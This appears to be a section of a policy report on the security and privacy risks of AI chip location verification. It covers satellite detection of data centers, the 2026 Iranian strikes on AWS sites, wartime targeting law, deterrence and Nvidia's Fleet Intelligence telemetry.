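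Satellite images can be more reliable than the builder's own statements. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete, but FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations that month.

A state can't expect to keep a campus of this size secret, even if its chips take no part in location verification. But satellite images show construction much better than they show what happens afterwards. According to FAS, parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity at a finished site, and they reveal little except that staff are probably there. A year of chip records could show when the operator replaced, moved or disconnected thousands of chips inside a building that looked the same from above.

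### Where satellites and permits fall short

Small clusters are much harder to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten examined what would be visible at three sizes:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Visible equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
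| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW threshold from a test by Joshua Clymer, whose software identified every data center above that size in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities than public researchers can. They also think a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though this would be difficult at the upper end.

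Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, the four civilian sites in the invented state would need between 14 and 48 MW each, and the military cluster about 5 MW. A state could also put such a cluster in an existing data center. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, and note that most data center power goes to work other than AI. They conclude that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, which is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers.

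Records of many chips would be most informative about the clusters that satellites are most likely to miss. This is a good reason for a verifier to want chip tracking, but it is also why a host state should worry about it.

Sales records can show who owns AI chips, but not where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. If an analyst knows only that a company owns 50,000 chips, a registry combined with location results would show which buildings they are in.

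#### Shared buildings

A military cluster inside a commercial data center is hidden even if everyone knows about the building. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, because companies often keep their rental deals secret. If the invented state moved its 4,000 military chips into the 40,000-chip campus, power use there would rise by about 10%, well within the error of an estimate based on cooling equipment. Round-trip times wouldn't distinguish the military chips from the commercial ones either. But the analyst could identify them from chip records if they had a different registered owner, used their own block of addresses or stopped responding at different times.

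#### Underground and underwater sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a determined state could build an underwater data center for training runs that need 100,000 H100 equivalents, but it would be so expensive that only secrecy would justify it. Satellites and checks on suppliers would probably catch the construction, but a completed site would be much harder to find. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones, and a state could pass off the excavation as mining or civil works.

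Rock and seawater don't affect how long a signal takes to travel through a fiber. If the chips in a mine reply to landmark servers, the operator loses much of the secrecy the state paid for. If they don't reply, a registry that lists them will show them as missing.

#### Knowing where to point the satellite

Chip records would also make satellite images more useful by helping analysts decide where to look more closely, a technique called "tipping and cueing." FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, but an analyst with chip records could start with a location estimate, an internet provider and a chip count. In Madison County, Epoch AI's researchers began with little more than the county's name, and a good location estimate could provide about as much information. The military warehouse would remain harder to recognize than an Amazon campus, but older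 images might show someone installing new chillers or a larger power connection shortly before the first chips responded.

Governments can sometimes keep satellite images off the market. In spring 2026 the American company Planet stopped releasing its images of the Middle East after a request from the Trump administration, according to FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Such a restriction wouldn't protect a host state if another government already held its chip records.

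### The Strava heat map

The fitness app Strava offers a precedent, because its records exposed military sites when combined, even though an enemy would have learned very little from any one of them. Strava uses GPS to record its users' runs and bicycle rides. In November 2017 it published an updated world map of where people exercised, with busier routes shown brighter. The map combined more than a billion activities from 27 million users, according to Guo's *How Fitness Trackers Reveal Military Secrets*.

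In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that he could easily identify American bases in Syria on Strava's activity map. WGBH's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed* (2018) describes military and aid outposts that showed up brightly against dark surroundings. Journalists then found bases that were not widely known, and Fortune (2018) reported that the map effectively showed soldiers' supply routes. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) notes that even one soldier's patrol could appear on it.

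Satellite images already showed most of these sites, as Bellingcat notes, citing The Verge. The fitness tracking map mainly added evidence of what people did there. For at least one large base that did not appear in Google's or Apple's satellite views, soldiers' jogging routes also revealed the internal layout, according to a Guardian report quoted in FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map*.

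Strava is an imperfect comparison for chip location verification. Its GPS tracks were accurate enough to follow a path through a base, whereas a timing check usually has an error of tens of kilometres or more. Strava also published its map, while a verifier would presumably try to keep its records confidential.

In other ways, chip records could reveal more than Strava's heat map did. Strava users could stay off the map by turning off location sharing, but an operator who stops a chip from replying puts it on a list of missing chips. A chip registry would also include the buyer's name, while the heat map didn't show who had made each track.

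A cluster of 4,000 chips would stand out in location records for a country with 10,000 accelerators but could go unnoticed among two million. Small allies with few other AI data centers therefore have more to lose from these records than the United States or China.

Nobody had set out to map military bases. The Pentagon had given its personnel thousands of Fitbit trackers to reduce obesity, and reviewed its policies only after Ruser's discovery. Location verification could create a similar problem if the officials responsible for stopping smugglers do not consider what else the records show.

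### Do companies already hold more than this?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check would collect very little data. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that timing would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 km). The fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, argues that companies already gather far more revealing data. For example, chip operators record each GPU's temperature and power use, and the power readings could reveal when a company is training a model. Location results would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

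The argument that location checks reveal little new is mostly convincing for ordinary commercial data centers. A cloud company's suppliers know where they delivered its chips, and outsiders can often find the building. A location result accurate to 80 km adds almost nothing, and a timing check does not show what the chips are computing.

The argument that location checks collect less data than existing monitoring is much weaker for a military cluster, because it overlooks who receives the data. The armed forces running the converted warehouse can keep its temperature and power readings on their own network, but a timing check has to send a reply to a landmark server outside it. Even if that reply contains little data, it matters if the recipient previously had none.

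The 50-mile figure also describes a single chip. A circle with that radius is too large to identify a small site, but if 4,000 chips within it share a network address, a buyer and a delivery date, those records together suggest that the chips are at the same site. IAPS says that location verification would not permit invasive, unilateral monitoring, because it lets owners make verifiable claims about roughly where their chips are. That is a fair description of a single check, but if every owner has to make such claims, the verifier will have a record of roughly where all the country's AI chips are.

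Leaving the data with companies provides only some protection. Strava combined and published its users' data without any government asking it to, and the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce require companies to supply location data for a government record.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a different reason to think the exposure is tolerable. He accepts that states may have to disclose the locations of sensitive data centers, but points out that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. So states will sometimes give up such secrets if they want an agreement enough. But as Baker also explains, the two superpowers had relied on satellites to track each other's ready-to-use nuclear weapons under some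 of their treaties, so each probably knew about many of the bases already. A state that disclosed a 5 MW cluster in a converted warehouse could be giving its rival a location that no satellite would have found.

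## Could the data make computing sites easier to attack in war?

Until 2026, the danger of revealing a data center's location to a wartime enemy was mostly theoretical. That March, Iran bombed data centers belonging to an American cloud company, apparently without secret information about their locations. The attacks show that states will target computing sites. They also help distinguish what an attacker can easily learn from what chip records might add.

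### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states in response. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Shahed 136 drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. It is still unclear whether that drone narrowly missed the data center or had a different target.

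AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from fire suppression, according to a statement carried by Fortune (2026). AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, physically separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks, so that a region can keep working if it loses one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack took two of the three UAE zones offline together, which was more than the design allowed for. Bahrain lost one zone. About 60 AWS services failed or were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and customers of the delivery company Careem and several large UAE banks noticed the effects.

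A second zone in AWS's Bahrain region failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence for the claim. On 15 September, AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or in one of the UAE zones, although most customers had already moved elsewhere (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

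Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Tom's Hardware reports that the IRGC also said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military workloads there. AWS declined to comment, and no public evidence confirms or refutes the claim. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said the more sensitive government workloads stay in US-only facilities but that the strikes might have affected contractor data.

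Iran has since threatened other companies. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran labeled sites linked to Microsoft, Google and others "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". In April, Iran threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Nvidia are backing.

### Did Iran need secret location data?

Iran almost certainly did not need location verification data to find large commercial data centers, and no public account suggests that it had any. As Kahn (2026) puts it, data centers "have an address", and a drone can hit it. Large commercial sites are visible from space and do not move, so Iran could have collected their coordinates years before the war.

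The strikes are therefore poor evidence that location verification would have helped Iran find these buildings. They more strongly suggest that a state at war will attack data centers it has found, even commercial ones whose military role is uncertain.

Iran knew where the buildings were but seems to have known much less about what they were for. If state television's explanation was sincere, the IRGC bombed the sites partly to find out, though Just Security understandably questions how bombing could have revealed it. A registry that named each chip's end user might have shown Iran which Gulf data centers, if any, served American forces. Iran could then have chosen its targets differently.

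### What an attacker has to know

Someone planning to destroy a computing site needs to know its coordinates, what it does, how important it is and whether it is still operating. Different records provide different parts of this information.

| Record | Where the site is | What it does | How important it is | Whether it is operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-country proofs | Country only | No information | National chip total only | Shows only that chips somewhere are replying |
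| Location estimates for many chips | A search area, usually tens of km wide or more | Little | Approximate number of chips at each site | Yes |
| Satellite positions for many chips | A building | Little | Number of chips in the building | Yes |
| Registry with owners and end users | An address, if the registry includes one | Often | Number and model of chips | Only if someone keeps it up to date |

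Knowing a computing site's location only to within a disc 100 km wide wouldn't let an attacker aim a missile at it, but would help an intelligence service search for it. The disc has a million times the area of a circle 100 metres wide, so an attacker firing into it at random would almost certainly hit nothing of value. In a country the size of Poland, however, it would cut the area to search by a factor of about 40. Analysts could then get frequent, detailed satellite images of the whole disc, and agents could look for someone at the local electricity company who remembers a request for an unusually large connection to a warehouse.

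If the search succeeds, the precision of the original record no longer matters, because an ordinary satellite image gives the building's coordinates to within a few metres. The image may also show where the building is weakest. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators, many of which are outdoors or on the roof.

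The search could also fail. The invented state's military cluster of 4,000 chips would be in one of many similar buildings around a large city, and the searchers might never identify it without another clue, such as the contractor's name.

An attacker could also use chip records to check whether a strike had worked. If all 4,000 chips stopped replying when the missiles landed and 2,500 replied again the next morning, the attacker would know that most of the cluster had survived and that another strike was needed. If the surviving chips later replied from another part of the country, the attacker would also learn where the armed forces had moved them. AWS released this kind of information when it posted the state of each zone on its public dashboard, because its customers needed it. A verifier that received live results would have much the same information about a secret military cluster,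 which the armed forces would never publish.

The host state would presumably disconnect its military chips as soon as fighting began. That would stop the live location results, but it would do little to protect a cluster in a fixed building, because earlier records would still show its location.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks on military objectives. The usual definition of a military objective comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but Just Security treats the definition as universally accepted, and it sets two conditions:

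- the object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action; and
- destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data center that stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs AI for weapons would meet the first condition, but one that holds only the personnel files of civilian officials with no military role would not. The second condition depends on the course of the war. If the armed forces trained a model at a site last year and have since moved it elsewhere, that past use alone does not make the site a target, though a firm plan to use the site in future can.

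A data center is a military objective only if that particular building serves the armed forces or is certain to do so in future. Amazon is one of four companies that won a large Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, but this does not make every Amazon building a military objective. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt about a building must treat it as civilian.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Gulf strikes were lawful under this test. Just Security finds too little public information to judge definitively, but concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not about to acquire one. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) considers them likely war crimes. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centers should not count as lawful targets at all, though it also wants governments and operators to take precautions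 to keep the sites from becoming targets. That position is hard to reconcile with the accepted definition when a site runs military operations.

The invented state's warehouse would be a military objective even if no one else knew about it. Secrecy protects it in practice, because an enemy that obeys the laws of war must not attack a building it can't identify. Unlike a timing check alone, a registry entry naming the defense ministry as end user would remove much of the doubt about what the building is.

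The same entry might also protect civilians. If an enemy knew which of the five sites was military, it would have less reason to attack the other four and a weaker excuse if it hit one by mistake. This is an argument for openness, but it depends on the enemy wanting to obey the law, and openness would expose the host state's most valuable site to attack.

### Buildings with both military and civilian users

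Armed forces increasingly rent computing power from the same companies that serve civilians. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a public cloud, and AWS hosts Maven, a targeting and intelligence system that the US military uses. The prevailing view is that once a building meets the definition of a military objective, all of it becomes a lawful target, including any floors that handle bank payments.

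An attacker must still weigh civilian harm against the expected military advantage, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive. States disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that civilian servers inside an indivisible military objective don't count separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that they do, and that the attacker must also consider less harmful methods, such as a cyber operation against the military servers alone. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths outside the building, for instance if a hospital depended on it, but not inconvenience, such as a day without mobile banking.

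Backup copies also affect this judgment. If the armed forces keep the same data at three sites, destroying one gains the attacker little, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack excessive. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilian staff at these sites may lose their protection if they directly participate in hostilities.

The law also requires the defending state to take feasible steps to keep civilians away from the effects of attacks. The obvious step is to put military computing in its own buildings, as South Korea did with its Defense Integrated Data Center. When North Korea hacked that center in 2016, civilian data and services were unaffected. But Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing capabilities that state-owned data centers alone could not. Defense.info, a military affairs website, describes mixing commercial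 and military work in one facility as "a liability rather than an efficiency".

For any state whose chips take part in location verification, following this advice makes secrecy harder. Keeping four thousand military chips in a commercial campus exposes the campus's other customers to attack. Moving the chips to their own building endangers fewer civilians but makes the chips easier to pick out, because the records then show a distinct group with one owner and one location. A state can't fully meet the law's aim of protecting civilians and also keep the chips secret unless it limits what the records contain.

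### Would visible clusters deter attacks or invite them?

One influential theory of deterrence treats visibility as a condition of peace, although this report has so far described it as a disadvantage for the host state. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described the theory in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other would destroy it in return.

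The argument is that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, might dominate all others. Its rivals would therefore act before it got that far. As Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they would launch cyberattacks on the leader's data centers, or even physically attack its computing and energy infrastructure. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

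The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can find the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want each side to be able to observe the other. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they also favor building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians. They want states to be able to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves consumers, so that states do not attack the wrong one.

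Location verification could help keep officials from misjudging a rival's intentions. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud service. Records showing those chips spread over forty commercial sites would make the cloud service explanation more believable. Without those records, frightened officials might act on their mistaken conclusion.

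AI Frontiers doubts that observation can be good enough, partly because counts of chips and data centers miss advances in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence services could confirm it. Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, contrasts AI progress, which leaves no trace in the air, with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters.

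Poor information could then set off the attack that MAIM is meant to prevent. Each side might expect its rival to strike if the rival believes a breakthrough is near, and so decide to strike first. Known locations make this worse because they give a frightened government the option to strike.

American analysts are already discussing that option. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States rehearse intervening against a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The exercise would explore what should trigger an intervention and what form it might take. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, said in September that agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to decide on extreme measures, which could include strikes on Chinese data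 centers. He acknowledged that such strikes could lead to all-out war. The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

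The risk depends largely on what a cluster is used for. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable, including that a state's ability to retaliate very likely survives a first strike. Bombing a campus that trains commercial models would leave the victim's missiles intact, so the attacker would have to expect retaliation. But if a cluster processes early-warning data or selects targets, destroying it at the start of a war might weaken the retaliation, which gives the other side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

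MAIM's case for visibility is therefore strongest for the largest training campuses, which rivals can already see from space. Location records would reveal the most about smaller, secret clusters, some of which serve the armed forces directly, so the critics have the better argument about those sites.

### Small, movable and backup clusters

Small clusters complicate that judgment, because a state could use several of them together for one large training run. A rival that could see only the big campuses might miss the project, and its threat of sabotage would then not deter the state. Chip records would reveal the small clusters, but these sites have little protection other than secrecy. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings, underground construction and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. A state might pay for them at a campus worth tens of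 billions of dollars, but it could hardly afford them for every converted warehouse that holds a small cluster.

Movable clusters depend less on keeping any one location secret. Amazon builds self-contained modular data centers for the US Defense Department that can operate in places with little infrastructure, and militaries want computing close to the fighting because long-distance connections add delay. A truck averaging 50 km an hour could carry a container of chips 100 km in two hours, so a position recorded in the morning might be useless by midday. For these clusters, how often the chips report their location matters more than how precisely they report it. An attacker could follow the container using hourly checks but would learn very little about where to aim from monthly ones. Even infrequent checks might eventually reveal the handful of sites the container keeps returning to for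 power and cooling.

Backup clusters protect a military system by forcing the attacker to destroy all of them. If an attacker has a chance *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* clusters, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *p*ⁿ. With three clusters and a 30% chance for each, that is 0.3³, or about 3%. If location records raise each chance to 90%, it becomes 0.9³, or about 73%. The real figure could be higher, because a single stolen registry could reveal all three sites, and the chances would then no longer be independent.

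The same arithmetic applies to MAIM. A threat to disable a rival's AI project is credible only if the attacker can also reach the backups, and records that make the threat credible also make a disarming first strike more practical. The host state could keep one of its three clusters out of the system, which would reduce the attacker's chance of destroying all three to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%. But if the rival discovered the third cluster, it would have good reason to suspect that others were missing from the records.

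## How could location data be stolen or used for pressure?

Even in peacetime, a rival could use location records to spy on a computing site, and a supplier's government could use them to pressure the site's owner. Both risks depend on who can see the records. Nvidia's fleet-management software, Fleet Intelligence, is the most useful example because it already sends data about customers' chips back to Nvidia.

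### What Fleet Intelligence collects

An operator installs a monitoring program on each server, and the program sends regular readings to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the program collects the server's public and private network addresses, its name on the network, the time it last started and the serial number of each GPU. It also measures temperature, power use and how hard each part of the chip is working. Nvidia gives ordinary maintenance reasons for collecting all of this. For example, serial numbers help with warranty claims, and restart times help explain faults.

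The software estimates location with Nvidia's own version of the timing check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that ping-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Fleet Intelligence can also hold a more precise location if the operator enters one. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes "compute zones", which are groups of servers in the same data center, state or country. An operator who names a zone after a building tells Nvidia which building the chips are in. The label is optional, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, so a cautious operator could enter only the country.

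The program runs on several generations of chips, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The company would receive the same kinds of readings from an older H100, but without cryptographic proof that they came from that chip. A site with older chips therefore reveals about as much information as a site with new ones, but with weaker evidence that the readings are genuine.

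Nvidia has published the program's source code so that outsiders can audit it, and customers can save a sample of the output to inspect. The company also says that the data flows only one way and that it cannot disable a GPU remotely, according to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today. An operator can use the code to check what data leaves the building, but not who looks at it once it reaches Nvidia's cloud.

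### How an optional tool became a requirement

In December 2025, Nvidia presented the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to reduce downtime and manage energy use. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The free service was generally available by May 2026.

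On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS, the US export-control agency, uses the tool's records in audits, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the worldwide total of 20.2 million leading AI chips cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. Three days after the announcement, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had built and deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling.

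So within a year, a maintenance tool became a source of evidence for a regulator. Nvidia may have had good reasons, since Congress was pressing it about smuggling, but the change shows how quickly a company can repurpose data it already collects. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to an operator who refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits.

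The requirement could affect a defense ministry that rents chips from a non-American neocloud, but it does not directly affect armed forces that own and run their chips.

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Google also tracks the location of its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security purposes. Google did not respond to a request for comment. If the report is right, location tracking is practical at a very large scale. But Google's example is little help in judging the danger to a host state, because Google is tracking equipment in its own data centers, whereas Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia information about equipment that belongs to someone else.

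### From the chip to the government

Suppose the invented state's armed forces rent their 4,000 military GPUs from a local neocloud instead of owning them. The neocloud has to run Fleet Intelligence, and several parties handle data about the converted warehouse.

| Where the data are | Who can read them | Who could demand them | How a thief might get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warehouse's servers | The neocloud's staff | The host state | Recruit an employee or break into the servers |
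| The internet route | Internet providers, which see addresses and timing but not encrypted contents | Governments along the route | Tap a cable or break into a router |
| The landmark | Nvidia, or a cloud company that rents out the server | The government of the country where it stands, or of the company that owns it | Break into the landmark |
| Nvidia's cloud | The neocloud's users and authorized Nvidia staff | The US government | Steal a password or an access key |
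| A BIS audit file | Officials working on the audit | Congress, the courts or other agencies | Recruit an official or break into the agency |

The host state has the most control at the first step, where it can vet the neocloud's staff and punish anyone who leaks. Its control weakens once the data leaves the country, because a foreign company has to obey its own government even if the customer objects.

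In some proposals, such as the IAPS plan to rent landmarks from cloud companies, the chip maker doesn't run the landmark servers that time the replies. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia runs those servers and also stores the other readings, so fewer companies have data about the warehouse, but Nvidia has a fuller view of it.

Nvidia's cloud is probably the most attractive target for a thief. It keeps data for 365 days by default, and users can download the inventory as a spreadsheet. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.6 made all the data available through a public interface for other software. Customers' software uses an access key, which works like a password, to retrieve their data. A thief who obtained a key with broad enough permissions could copy a year of records remotely. Nvidia lets customers limit what each key can do, and version 1.6 also added a firewall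 and a limit on how fast software can make requests.

Nvidia may also know who is renting the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is accurate, Nvidia could, for example, match a defense contractor's request for 4,000 GPUs with 4,000 GPUs that later start sending readings from one network.

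At the last step, BIS could use the results to decide what to investigate. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that location verification would let the agency tell which chips have very likely not been smuggled and which "warrant further investigation". Chips at a secret site that refused to report would probably fall into the second group, and more officials would then look at the site.

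Each extra copy of the location data gives a thief another target. If each holder has a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, and breaches are independent, the chance that at least one of two holders is breached over five years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. With five holders, it is 1 − 0.95²⁵, about 72%. The 5% is invented, and real holders differ greatly in how well they protect data, but the risk grows with the number of copies at any plausible rate.

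Foreign intelligence services already have reasons to be interested in Nvidia. After the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November, it said an independent investigation would continue into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The reports concern his relationship with a former executive of Singapore-based Megaspeed whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers also raised concerns about Huang's electronic devices (Boggs, *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*, 2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). These allegations concern a person, not stolen location records, but they suggest that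 a host state should consider spies inside or close to a chip maker as well as hackers outside it.

### What a spy could do with the records

No spy is publicly known to have used AI chip location records, so the uses below are conjecture. Each relies on ordinary espionage methods, and the records would mainly save the spy time.

Location records could help an intelligence service decide where to send agents, since it can't recruit someone at every warehouse around a large city. If the records point to one neocloud and one district, the service can concentrate on the neocloud's technicians, the electricians who serve the building and the firm that guards it. Fleet Intelligence's records may also include a name, since the release notes mention a "point of contact" label, which Nvidia previously called "people in charge".

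**Tampering with deliveries.** A spy who wants to plant a device in a secret cluster has to know what the site will order and when. A year of records would show how quickly the cluster was growing and which equipment it used. Nvidia's program reports the maker, model and serial number of each server's disks as well as its GPUs, so the spy could prepare a modified disk that matched the others in the building.

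**Eavesdropping at close range.** Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and causes small changes in the power supply, and both vary with the work it is doing. A receiver may have to be in the next building to pick them up, so a location estimate 30 km wide is useless for eavesdropping until someone has found the address. Fleet Intelligence could make the eavesdropping partly unnecessary, because its readings distinguish the low-precision arithmetic common in AI from the double-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulation. A long run of heavy low-precision work would suggest that the site was training an AI model, though the readings would not reveal what the model was for.

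Stolen records could help a hacker break into a data center's network. The records pair each server's public address with the versions of its operating system, GPU driver and firmware. The service also checks servers against Nvidia's database of known security flaws, so that customers know what to repair. Anyone who stole the results would learn which machines were still vulnerable. Location matters least for this use, since a hacker can attack an address from anywhere, but it could help the hacker tell a military server from thousands of commercial ones.

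Most of this would come from the maintenance readings, not the location check, which supports the CAIS Action Fund's point that companies already gather more revealing data. But the first tool Nvidia has made compulsory for some buyers combines the two. Operators can switch individual components on or off, though it is unclear how much a neocloud could switch off and still satisfy Nvidia.

### Pressure from the verifier

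A verifier could use records it holds lawfully to pressure a host state into changing its behavior. Some forms of this pressure are closer to existing practice than others.

#### Withholding licenses and supplies

Governments already decide who may buy advanced chips and change their decisions for political reasons. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of chips being diverted. The same rule requires overseas data centers to get a US license before supplying more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. In July, the bureau had eased other export controls for the United Arab Emirates, citing the country's status as a major US defense partner and its support for American security interests.

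Nvidia also has leverage over neoclouds because, according to Faisal, it can take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule.

None of these decisions is known to have relied on location results, so using the results to punish a particular site is still conjecture, though not hard to imagine. If 5% of the warehouse's chips failed each year, the neocloud would need 200 replacements a year, and it would want newer chips after a few years. An American official who disliked how the cluster was being used could delay that neocloud's licenses while approving everyone else's.

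Today's licensing rules treat whole countries as risky, which annoys many honest buyers and strains diplomatic relations. Records of individual sites would let a verifier apply pressure more narrowly. That would be fairer to other buyers, but it would also make pressure easier to use, because it would strain diplomatic relations less.

#### Demanding explanations for chips that moved

Demands of this kind already occur, though not because of location verification. The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China, and Huang told senators that Nvidia was still looking into companies linked to it. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. The demand shows that correspondence between a regulator and a chip maker may not stay private.

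Such questions are reasonable in a smuggling case, but they would be much harder for the warehouse to answer. If the armed forces moved 500 of its chips to a base near the border, the verifier could ask where the chips had gone. An honest answer would reveal the deployment, and a refusal would look like smuggling. A verifier that wanted to learn about military deployments would always have a lawful reason to ask about missing chips.

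#### Threatening or disabling a site

Iran's threat to destroy Stargate UAE shows that a state will threaten a data center by name, but that project's location was already public. There are no public reports of a verifier using confidential chip records to threaten a secret site. A verifier that wanted to do this might only have to tell the host state privately that it had found the cluster. The host state would then have to consider moving the chips, which would be expensive, even if the verifier never intended to attack.

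Disabling the chips remotely would be a more direct form of coercion. In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper license, though he accepted that this would be harder to build than location verification. A government that controlled those licenses could shut down a foreign cluster. Nvidia denies that its GPUs contain a kill switch, and the Chip Security Act would not require one.

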